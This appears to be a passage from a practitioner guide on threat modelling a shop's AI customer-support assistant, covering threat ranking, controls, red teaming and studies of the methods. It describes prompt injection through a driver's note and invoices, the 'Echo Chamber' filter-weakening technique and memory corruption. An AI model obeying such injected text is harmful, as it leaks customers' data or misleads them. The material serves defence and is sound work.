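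ATLAS also records how much evidence there is for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has been shown to work in research, "demonstrated" if it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the data, lists direct prompt injection as "realized" (*Direct*) and getting data through an agent's tools as "demonstrated" (*AI Agent Tools*). These labels are useful evidence that an attack is possible, but the shop can't use them to estimate how often to expect it, because one real incident is enough for the top label.

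Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel see a practical problem with starting from ATLAS. For each attack, a team has to fit every step to the product and decide whether all the steps are possible. It also has to understand every system involved, including the provider's. The researchers would rather analyse the product once, record what each weakness lets an attacker do to each asset, and reuse those records for many attacks. For a small team, it seems sensible to start with the answer sheet and look up ATLAS only for the leading threats.

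### Two ways to rank the threats

The team scores each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The scores below are invented for this example, and scores in a real meeting before release would also be mostly guesses. An impact of 3 means a loss of several thousand dollars, and 5 means lasting harm to people outside the shop.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undeserved refunds | 4 | 3 | 12 |
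| 2. A stranger's orders | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4. Runaway bill | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3. Leak through the delivery note | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6. Invented policy | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5. Stolen key | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Disputed refund | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Many organisations rank threats by likelihood times impact, which puts refund abuse first. Microsoft recommends ranking by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Ranking by impact puts disclosure of a stranger's orders first, followed by the delivery note and the stolen key, and moves refund abuse down to joint fourth.

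Multiplication makes most sense when the numbers are real quantities. If a threat occurs 12 times a year and costs 2,000 dollars each time, its expected cost is 24,000 dollars a year. A shop that can absorb such losses should usually spend its time where it saves the most money. If it ignored likelihood, it could end up guarding against very unlikely accidents while customers collected refunds every day.

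Scores from 1 to 5 don't work like this, because a 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as a 2. Suppose a likelihood of 4 means once a month and 2 means once in ten years, while an impact of 3 means a loss of 2,000 dollars and 5 means 500,000. Refund abuse then costs an average of 24,000 dollars a year and disclosure costs 50,000, which reverses their order in the table. If disclosure happens once in 25 years, its average cost falls to 20,000 dollars a year and refund abuse ranks first again. Nobody at the shop can tell whether a new kind of attack will happen once in ten years or once in 25.

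Microsoft's main argument against multiplication is that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so a low likelihood is falsely reassuring. This hardly applies to a small shop with 2,000 conversations a day, where something that happens once in a million conversations would occur about every 500 days.

The shop has a better reason to follow Microsoft's rule. The team can work out the impact from the design because it knows what an order record contains, but the likelihood depends on strangers' interest and on tricks that nobody has invented yet. The losses from refund fraud also fall on the shop, which chose to offer automatic refunds and can absorb some fraud. A leaked address harms customer 91, who may never have opened the chat window, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

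The shop should therefore probably use impact to decide what it must fix before release, and expected cost to plan the rest of the work. Neither rule accounts for how hard a threat is to fix. If removing a tool takes an afternoon, the team may as well do it first, whatever the threat's rank.

### What repeated attempts do to a likelihood score

The team gave disclosure a likelihood of 2 because few people both know a stranger's surname and postcode and want to see their orders. But an attacker who doesn't care whose orders they see can keep guessing surnames and postcodes.

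If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Suppose one postcode in 100 has a customer called Smith. A script that enters "Smith" with a random postcode has a 1% chance of finding someone's orders. After 100 tries, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 300 it is about 95%. At 20 messages an hour, one account can make 100 tries in five hours, and ten accounts can make them in half an hour.

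A likelihood of 2 now looks too low for disclosure. If the team raises it to 3, the product rises from 10 to 15, above the 12 for refund abuse, and disclosure ranks first under both rules.

The same formula is less alarming for refunds. If each attempt to get an undeserved 50-dollar refund has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, but on average they produce only one, worth 50 dollars. The formula matters most for threats where one success does most of the harm.

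Attempts to attack a language model are often not independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 different wordings, of which one always works and 99 never do. A wording picked at random has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker repeats that wording 100 times, the chance is still 1%, but if they try each wording once, they are certain to succeed. The formula gives 63%, which is wrong in both cases.

It also gives too high a figure when some targets are much harder than others and the team uses the average success rate for *p*, as Anthropic's coding tests suggested.

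Attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting* describes attackers who revise a prompt until it works consistently, so *p* rises over time. The shop can limit *n* by suspending an account after five suspicious requests, although the attacker may have other accounts. The best protection against repeated attempts is a check that makes *p* zero. If the refund service correctly rejects every refund over 50 dollars, a thousand differently worded requests for 51 dollars will all fail.

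### Removing the order search

AWS recommends at least one preventive and one detective control for each threat. A preventive control stops the attack or makes it harder, and a detective control alerts someone when it is happening.

The preventive control for the disclosure of strangers' orders is to remove "find order". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* distinguishes three causes of this kind of problem: a tool does more than the feature needs, has wider permissions than it needs, or acts without enough checking. One of its examples is a tool that developers tried out and replaced but never disconnected from the model.

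Customers who have lost an order number still need help, so the shop adds an ordinary web form that sends the number to the email address on the order, whoever fills in the form. If a stranger enters customer 91's surname and postcode, the only result is an email to customer 91, and a limit on emails per order stops this from becoming a nuisance. Honest customers have to leave the chat and check their email, but that is a small inconvenience for the benefit of removing a search across every order.

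The changed flow looks like this:

```
Before:  model -> backend -> "find order" (surname, postcode)
         -> order service -> any matching person's orders

After:   model -> backend -> "get order" (order number)
         + customer's token -> order service checks the owner
         -> this customer's order, or a refusal
```

The draft's "get order" tool already took the customer's number from the login session. The team adds a token for that customer, so the backend no longer needs a credential that can read every order.

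For detection, the backend compares the owner of every returned order with the logged-in customer and raises an alert if they differ. The team also creates a decoy order for a customer who doesn't exist, and any request that returns it triggers the same alert. There should be almost no alerts, and an employee examines each one straight away because Microsoft suggests manual escalation and human review for rare but severe failures.

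An attacker who has stolen customer 91's password can still read customer 91's orders, in the chat or on the website. The order service's check could also contain a bug that the alert doesn't catch. The team lowers the likelihood to 1, which reduces the product to 5. Under Microsoft's rule, the threat still ranks first because its impact is still 5. A team using that rule has to reduce a threat's impact to move it down the list. The shop therefore removes phone numbers from what "get order" returns and shows only the town of the delivery address, which reduces the impact to 4.

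### Limiting undeserved refunds

The draft lets the assistant call an endpoint that relies on an employee's judgement. The team builds a separate endpoint for customer refunds and blocks the assistant from the staff endpoint.

```
Before:  model -> backend -> staff refund endpoint
         (up to 50 dollars per call) -> payment company

After:   model -> backend -> customer refund endpoint
         (owner, delivery date, earlier refunds, totals)
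         -> payment company, or staff queue if over a limit
```

The new endpoint accepts only orders that belong to the customer and arrived within the last 30 days. It refunds at most 50 dollars in total per order and 2,000 dollars a day across all customers. These checks are the preventive control for repeated refunds and refunds on other people's orders. They can't verify that a mug is cracked, so they only limit the loss from false damage claims. OWASP similarly says that logging and rate limits won't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage.

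Small false claims are likely to be frequent, and Microsoft recommends automated controls for frequent failures. The shop sends an alert when the day's refunds reach 1,000 dollars and flags customers who claim unusually often. Staff also examine 20 randomly chosen refunds a week, including the photographs. If 10% of refunds are undeserved, the repeated-attempts formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, that a sample of 20 will include at least one. An employee still has to recognise it as false, which may be difficult if the photograph is convincing.

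Until somebody reacts to the alert, a determined group could still take 2,000 dollars a day and force honest customers into the staff queue. Individual customers will also get away with an occasional lie. The shop accepts these risks.

### Closing the path from the delivery note

The team replaces the driver's free text with a short list of status codes. It also makes the chat window display replies as plain text. Either change would block the path in statement 3. The second is also needed because an attachment can contain the same kind of instruction as a note.

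```
Before:  driver's note -> order record -> context window
         -> reply with an image -> browser -> driver's server

After:   driver's choice from a list -> order record
         -> context window -> plain-text reply -> browser
```

For detection, the backend raises an alert whenever a reply contains the code for an image. The image won't load, but the code probably means that some text has steered the model, and staff can check the log to find where that text came from. Occasional false alarms are likely, because models sometimes add image code on their own.

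The remaining risk is in the wording of the reply. A forwarded invoice might contain an instruction that makes the assistant tell a customer to ring a fraudster. The shop could prevent this by refusing attachments, but then customers couldn't send pictures of damaged goods. The shop therefore keeps attachments and shows its real phone number beside the chat window, which will help some customers but not all.

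### The remaining threats

The other four threats need less work. The token budget limits the runaway bill by cutting the most one account can cost from $10 an hour to $1.

| Threat | Preventive control | Detective control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Runaway bill | A token budget for each customer and an hourly spending limit for the feature | An alert at half the hourly limit | An attacker with many accounts can use up the limit and leave other customers with only the help articles |
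| 5. Stolen key | A secret store that only the backend can read, and a spending limit at the provider if it stops requests | A daily comparison of the provider's usage figures with the backend's log | A thief can use the key until the shop cancels it |
| 6. Invented policy | Software that inserts the returns period from the current help article | A weekly comparison of sampled answers with the articles | The model may still get other policies wrong |
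| 7. Disputed refund | A button the customer clicks to request the exact refund, with a record of the click | A monthly comparison of refunds with recorded clicks | Someone using a stolen password can click the button too |

AWS advises teams to look for controls that appear against several threats, because one well-built control can reduce several risks. At the shop, a log that ties each tool call to a logged-in customer supports the controls for statements 1, 2 and 7. The team might build the log early even though the disputed refund, the threat it most obviously addresses, is last in both rankings.

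The team records its decisions alongside the threat statements. The published threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is a useful pattern. Each of its entries lists the ATLAS technique, the attack route, the affected components, the current mitigations, the remaining risk and recommendations. If the courier later asks the shop to bring back free-text notes, the team can check the entry for statement 3 to see why it removed them.

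## When the questions are asked, who answers them and how the answers are checked

The shop's engineers brought their draft to the security team while "find order" was still easy to remove. In a company with dozens of product teams, this won't happen reliably without a routine.

### From proposal to release

The routine can start with a ten-minute intake form. The questions cover what the feature will do, which model it uses and who runs that model, whose text the model will read, what its output can change or send, and who owns the feature. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will guess.

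The security team then decides which features need a full review. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* suggests judging each system's risk by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. The bank Bradesco uses a classification tree with three questions, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026). They cover whether the project uses personal data, whether it responds live or processes data in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Together, the answers determine the project's risk level and the controls it needs.

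The shop could use a simpler rule and give a full review to any feature whose model reads outsiders' text or private records, or whose output can trigger an action nobody checks first. A tool that drafts product descriptions for staff to edit would need only the form.

Suppose a company gets 40 proposals a month and a full review takes three people three hours. Fully reviewing every proposal would take 360 hours of work. If someone spends 15 minutes on each form and only eight proposals need the full review, the total is 82 hours.

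Slow reviews also encourage people to avoid them. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still apply review processes designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. Help Net Security reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. The interviews don't show how often this happens, but it is plausible.

The full review is a session with the people building the feature. Yun (2026), a developer, writes in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* that "What are we working on?" felt familiar because developers constantly turn business requirements into software. So drawing the diagram together is a good way to start. TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI*, by a Gartner analyst, recommends including people from the business side too. At the shop, a support manager will know more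 about refund fraud than the engineers.

Each control from the session becomes a ticket in the builders' existing tracker, with an owner, a link to its threat statement and a test that must pass before the ticket is closed. "Reject refunds that bring an order's total above 50 dollars" is a much better ticket than "Improve refund security", because nobody can tell when the latter is finished.

Finally, a named person decides whether to release the feature. The head of support could reasonably accept some refund fraud, but shouldn't have sole authority to accept a leak of customers' addresses. The decision can also be to release only part of the feature. If the refund limits aren't ready, for example, the shop can release the assistant without its refund tool.

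### What AWS and TUI report

At AWS, a security engineer from outside the product team reviews every product before launch, and the product team has to provide a threat model to start the review. Product teams grew faster than the security team, so the reviews became a bottleneck. AWS responded by training volunteers in the product teams as Security Guardians.

A Guardian helps the product team start its threat model early. Before the security engineers see anything, the Guardian checks the design documents, the threat model, the automated scan results and whether the product is ready for penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in). The product team remains accountable for security, and the security engineers still do the final review.

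AWS reports that teams with a volunteer had 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings during reviews, and that their reviews took about 26.9% less time. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison. These teams may have cared more about security in the first place, and fewer findings could mean either safer designs or less thorough reviews. The figures also cover AWS's products in general, not generative AI features specifically.

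*Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) points to an account by Amazon and the travel company TUI of how TUI uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, to scale threat modelling for more than 100 teams. Shostack finds many of the design decisions interesting. The number of teams indicates how widely TUI uses the programme, but not whether it works. Testing that would require comparing flaws in the participating teams' software with those in similar software from teams outside the programme.

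### Who can answer, and what to do when nobody can

Few people can answer all four attack-context questions, and some of the answers will be missing at first.

| Question | Who usually knows | What to do if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The engineer who wrote the model call | Read the name in the backend's settings, and assume the provider can change the model |
| How is it served? | Infrastructure engineers and whoever signed the provider's contract | Assume the provider keeps prompts and won't stop runaway spending |
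| Which interfaces? | Frontend developers, the owner of each data source, and staff who read the logs | Send a marked test message and trace where it appears |
| With whose permissions? | The owner of each API that the tools call | Try each tool's credential on another test customer's record |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). AWS thinks the people closest to building and running an application should own its threat model.

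A provider's internal safeguards are harder to find out about. The provider may screen prompts for attacks, but the shop can't inspect the filter, and the provider may not want to describe it in detail. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers of large cloud providers still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended. The shop can send known attacks and see what gets through, but a good result only shows that the filter stopped those attacks that day.

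The team should therefore ask the provider in writing, record the answer and its date, and score the threat as if the filter didn't exist. If the threat is then too serious to accept, the shop has to reduce what the model can see or do. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly requires an organisation that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.

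### Which changes reopen the threat model

A release decision applies to the design that the team reviewed. Five kinds of change should reopen it:

| Change | What to ask again | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Do the old test results still hold? | The provider retires the pinned version |
| New tool | What could an attacker do with it? | The assistant can now change a delivery address |
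| New data source | Who can write to it? | Retrieval now includes product reviews, which any customer can write |
| New user group | What may these users see, and what might they try? | The courier's staff get access |
| New serving arrangement | Who now holds the keys, prompts and logs? | The shop adds a model gateway |

AWS's additional triggers are changes to login, permissions or logging, and news about attacks. News about attacks matters because a threat can become more likely while the feature stays the same.

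The UK code's trigger is broader and covers any new or updated setting or configuration option that creates a security risk. The code also requires developers to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. If the shop adds product reviews to retrieval, the team can add an interface to the inventory, trace its paths and leave the answers about serving unchanged, without repeating the whole session.

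### Turning threat statements into tests

A tester can derive most of a test from a threat statement by imitating the source, setting up the prerequisites, trying the action and looking for the impact. AWS turns its threat models into automated tests that run as part of software development, and uses the threats to set the scope of penetration tests.

The team can run many of these tests without successfully attacking the model. They can replace the model with a short program that always returns the malicious output, then check whether the rest of the system handles that output safely.

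| Threat | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undeserved refunds | The stand-in requests 51 dollars on one order, then 30 dollars twice on another | The service pays only the first 30 dollars |
| 2. A stranger's orders | One test customer requests another's order. A fake order service then returns it anyway | The real service refuses, and the fake one's reply sets off the alert |
| 3. Leak through the delivery note | The tester submits free text as a driver. The stand-in then replies with an image | The database rejects the text, and the browser doesn't request the image |
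| 4. Runaway bill | One account sends 500 long requests at once | Spending stops at the token budget |
| 5. Stolen key | The tester uses a spare provider key outside the backend | The next daily comparison reveals the extra usage |
| 6. Invented policy | The tester asks about the returns period in 50 ways, edits the help article and asks again | Every reply matches the current article |
| 7. Disputed refund | The stand-in requests a refund before the customer clicks the button | The service pays nothing until the click, then logs the customer and amount |

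The team has to run the sixth test many times on the real model, along with any test of a risk that no outside control removes, such as an invoice that makes the assistant recommend a fraudster's phone number. By the repeated-attempts formula, 300 runs without a successful attack are reasonable evidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, but only for the wordings the team tried. The team should decide before seeing the results what attack success rate it will accept.

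### What red teaming adds

In red teaming, authorised testers try to break the feature as a real attacker would. They test the running system, which may differ from the one people described in the design review. For example, if a forgotten test server still offers "find order", the diagram won't show it, but an attacker may find it.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft in July, so details may have changed.

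In the draft, testers first agree on objectives and rules. At the shop, the rules might limit them to test accounts and simulated payments. They then learn what they can from outside, for instance by guessing the model family from how it refuses requests. Their map of trust boundaries and data flows resembles the one from the design review, and any difference between the two is worth investigating.

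During exploitation, the testers attack the feature. NeuralTrust's own "Echo Chamber" technique gets a model to refer back to its earlier replies until its safety filters weaken. Design reviewers can predict that a customer might weaken the filters over several messages, but not which conversation will work or how often. In the persistence phase, the testers check whether an attack outlasts the chat session, for example by corrupting the agent's memory.

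The draft recommends reporting several measures, including attack success rate, recall (the share of attacks that a detector catches) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). A high false-positive rate can make a detector unusable. At 2,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate gives staff about 20 false alarms to check every day. In the final phase, each successful attack becomes a regression test, which the team reruns after every change to see whether the problem has returned.

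Most red teaming comes late, because testers need something to attack. If they discover that every tool uses one powerful service account, fixing it may delay the release by weeks. They also work for a limited time, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a feature is safe.

A guide from Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) starts with individual prompts and then moves to attacks on the whole system, which makes failures easier to trace. The UK code recommends independent testers, who are less likely to share the builders' assumptions.

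### Which rules call for this analysis

The UK code of 31 January 2025 is voluntary, but organisations that follow it must analyse threats to their AI systems and test those systems before deployment. The shop would probably count as both a developer and a system operator, because it builds and runs the assistant.

The code's section on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks: data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). Prompt injection appears in the code's introduction but not among these examples, so a shop that treated the examples as a complete list would miss its main threat.

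The European standards body ETSI turned the UK's work into an international specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, announced in April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). A European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes it as building on the UK code and earlier guidelines from British and American agencies. The standard covers generative AI. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard's entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a team shouldn't assume that following the standard satisfies EU law.

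Two EU laws are binding within their scope. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" placed on the EU market to assess cybersecurity risks and take the results into account during design. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents started on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act probably doesn't cover a chat window on the shop's website, but it might cover a mobile app and any backend the app needs to work.

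Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, though this requirement doesn't apply yet. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an assistant that handles parcels and small refunds normally wouldn't count as high-risk. If the shop later built a tool to rank job applications, that tool probably would.

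### Can design reviews keep pace with AI-written code?

Apiiro, a security company, claims that AI coding agents have made older threat modelling irrelevant because they change a system's architecture "every minute". Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists* presents this claim alongside the automated tool Apiiro sells. ThreatModeler also sells an automated tool, and AWS (2026) has a similar one in public preview.

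Companies that built tools for their own engineers make the same complaint as sellers. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* says that relying on manual threat models would have caused bottlenecks as the company grew, and Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* blames similar delays on the number of teams designing things at once. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) had already named frequent releases as a strain. Reviews clearly fall behind, but much of the problem seems to come from having many teams and few reviewers, which was true before coding agents became common.

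Apiiro also treats every code change as a design change. An agent might rewrite the shop's chat window 40 times in a week without adding a tool, a data source or a permission. The answers to the four questions would stay the same, so the team would have no reason to hold another session.

Apiiro makes a stronger case about drift, where the running system gradually stops matching the reviewed design. A coding agent could connect a new tool during a routine change, and a monthly workshop might not catch it for weeks. Software can help by comparing the code with the threat model. Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates* (2026) reports that ThreatModeler's tool proposes updates for a person to review.

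But if a tool proposes hundreds of updates a day, people have to read them, and the bottleneck returns. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* recommends letting AI draft the diagram and threats for experts to review. It also warns that a reviewer who faces 100,000 outputs a day will approve whatever arrives.

The shop can keep the number small by watching only the files that determine the answers. Its code repository can block any change to the tool list, the pinned model name, the retrieval sources or the assistant's credentials until a named reviewer approves it. A coding agent can then rewrite the chat window freely, but it can't give the assistant a new tool without that reviewer's approval, as long as it can't edit the rule or approve its own change.

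## What studies show about threat-modelling methods for generative AI

A reviewer can block a dangerous change only if they notice the danger. Researchers have tested how well people spot dangers with STRIDE, but mostly with students and ordinary software. Few studies cover generative AI features, and most of those are small.

### How many threats do people miss?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published what they believed to be the first measurements of STRIDE's effectiveness and the effort it requires in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), when STRIDE was 16 years old. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, noted which STRIDE threat types applied to each element, and looked for threats using a catalogue of typical ones. Two experts then checked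 the results.

An average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but teams found only 36% of the threats that applied (recall). Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing them up was included. At the faster rate, three people would find about 16 threats in a three-hour review, with no time left to document them.

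The missed threats were all in the catalogue the students were using, so giving people a checklist doesn't guarantee that they will work through it. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the teams. The catalogue has 20 entries for denial of service, and teams missed almost three times as many threats of that type as they found. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

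The students rated the steps easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Experienced professionals might do better, but a product team reviewing its first generative AI feature may not include any.

Teams can probably choose whichever variant of STRIDE they find easier. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element with teams that examined each interaction between elements. It found no significant difference in precision or productivity, but it couldn't show that the variants were equally good.

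Data-flow diagrams may also matter less than their central place in the method suggests, at least for checking threats already written down. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries judged a list of real and invented threats. When students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data-flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they did.

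The experiment suggests that following one request step by step, as in the cracked mug example, gives reviewers much of what they need to check a threat. It doesn't show that teams can find threats equally well without a data-flow diagram.

### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried out methods designed for AI on a real product. Their literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, and they kept eight after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts. Four of the eight dealt with generative AI, and two of those described the same method. That left three methods, all of which the researchers tested:

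- **AIaaS** (short for "AI as a service") sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process. For each group, it lists STRIDE threats and possible mitigations.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks instead of assets. It sorts them by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input, and gives advice on which to deal with first.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds AI assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the data-flow diagram. Its software then helps to identify threats using MITRE ATLAS and a similar OWASP resource. It was the only one of the three with a tool.

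The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Like the shop's assistant, it feeds outsiders' text and customer records to a language model.

The researchers applied each method themselves, focusing on four processes that involve generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the threats with OWASP's 2025 list for language models. One of its ten entries, on weaknesses in the index used for retrieval, didn't apply. The last column below adds the attack-context question closest to each of the other nine.

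| OWASP entry (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Closest attack-context question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | Which interfaces? |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whose permissions? |
| Supply chain | No | No | No | Which model? |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which model? |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No | Which interfaces? |
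| Excessive agency | No | No | No | Whose permissions? |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No | How is it served? |
| Misinformation | No | No | No | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | How is it served? |

AIaaS covered three of the nine entries and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods missed the same five.

The "no" for AIaaS on prompt injection is a little harsh, because the method includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour. Prompt injection works in much the same way. But the researchers counted an entry as covered only when the match was clear.

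Excessive agency is the most worrying gap. At the shop, it includes both "find order" and the assistant's access to the staff's refund endpoint. A team that relied on one of these methods might have spent an afternoon assessing the risk of poisoned training data, then released the assistant with "find order" still connected.

The gap probably comes from the methods' focus on attacks against a model and its data, which leaves out what the surrounding software lets the model do. The three methods also had no way to show third-party libraries or other supply-chain components in the diagram.

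The last column of the table is limited evidence, because a question can touch on a topic without leading a team to the threat. The four questions also share one of the gaps, since none of them is about misinformation.

The study covers only one system, and the researchers had no independent list of the threats that system faced. The table therefore shows how many kinds of threat each method covered, not what share of the actual threats it found.

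Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven points in the survey, including the effort of regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the others on several points, perhaps because one of its three targets is the model and this company buys its models from a provider. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats involving people's behaviour, such as trusting a wrong answer.

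One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted short training sessions, clear ownership, a connection to their ticketing system, and templates such as checklists.

These developers had read a report on the methods but hadn't used them, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report also told them how many OWASP entries each method had covered, which may partly explain their preference for ThreatFinderAI.

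### STRIDE-AI and its one test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, propose a process with six phases: defining the scope, listing assets, modelling threats, looking for vulnerabilities, testing them and reporting. A web tool takes the reviewer through the phases and locks each one until the previous one is complete. (An earlier method from 2021 has the same name.)

The third phase uses STRIDE, with each threat type redefined for generative AI. Spoofing means running a fake model service that collects people's prompts, and tampering means poisoning the data or the model. Repudiation means losing the records that would trace an output to its source. Information disclosure means recovering training data through repeated queries, denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training.

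These meanings would help a team that has only worked on ordinary software, but taken literally they leave out much of what could go wrong at the shop. They don't cover a customer who gets a stranger's address through "find order", because no training data is recovered, and they may not cover one who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund, because that doesn't necessarily bypass any safety training. It seems better to add the new meanings to the old ones than to replace the old ones.

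Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their process on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote 50 attack prompts in five categories and ran each three times. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

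At first, 80% of attacks succeeded. The researchers then stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put emails between tags that marked them as data, and the success rate fell to 15%. The paper presumably rounds to the nearest 5%, since its results for individual categories include 85% and 15%, which are impossible with 30 runs.

The fall from 80% to 15% shows that the two defences worked against these prompts. It is much weaker evidence for the threat-modelling method, because a team could have added the same tags without using STRIDE-AI. Testing the method would have required a second team that analysed the chatbot in some other way. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the 15% figure may not hold against attackers who adapt.

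In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot read a malicious email, then replied that it had made a customer an administrator and listed users' passwords. The paper doesn't describe any tool that could have changed the customer's role or retrieved passwords, so the model may have made up both the promotion and the passwords. A permissions review would have settled this by checking which tools the chatbot had.

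Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one sandbox case isn't enough and that their risk scores depend heavily on the reviewer's judgement. They plan a study in which several reviewers use the method.

### Threat models written by language models

If people miss almost two-thirds of the threats in a catalogue, a language model might find more. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using a language model to write threat models for applications that also contain one. The software would retrieve design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, add them to a prompt, and check the quality of the language model's output. When someone added a component, it would regenerate the threat model for people to review.

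At that stage, they had tried only a simple version. When they described a small application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, it gave them a choice of frameworks and the option to analyse the whole system or one part. They found this encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many threats the model found or missed.

A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) reported a much better test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They compared ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE, on two applications that developers had deliberately filled with flaws for security practice. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

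| Application | Tool and input | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud system | ThreMoLIA, diagrams and description | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool, same input | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, a banking application | ThreMoLIA, diagrams and description | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two configurations with extra documents, combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool, diagrams and description | 35 of 63 (56%) |

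The fairest comparison for VulnBank is between 73% and 56%, because the higher figure for ThreMoLIA depends on documents that Microsoft's tool didn't have. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all ten. A shop that used only Microsoft's tool on its assistant would probably get little help with the new part of the design.

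More documents didn't always help. ThreMoLIA covered 54 of VulnBank's flaws when given one set of extra information and 52 when given more. The two results combined covered 58, so it may be worth running such a tool more than once.

Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves. GPT-5 may also have been trained on text about the two applications, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk. The biggest limitation is that they measured only coverage. A tool that listed every known threat would score 100%, even though someone would have to read through the whole list.

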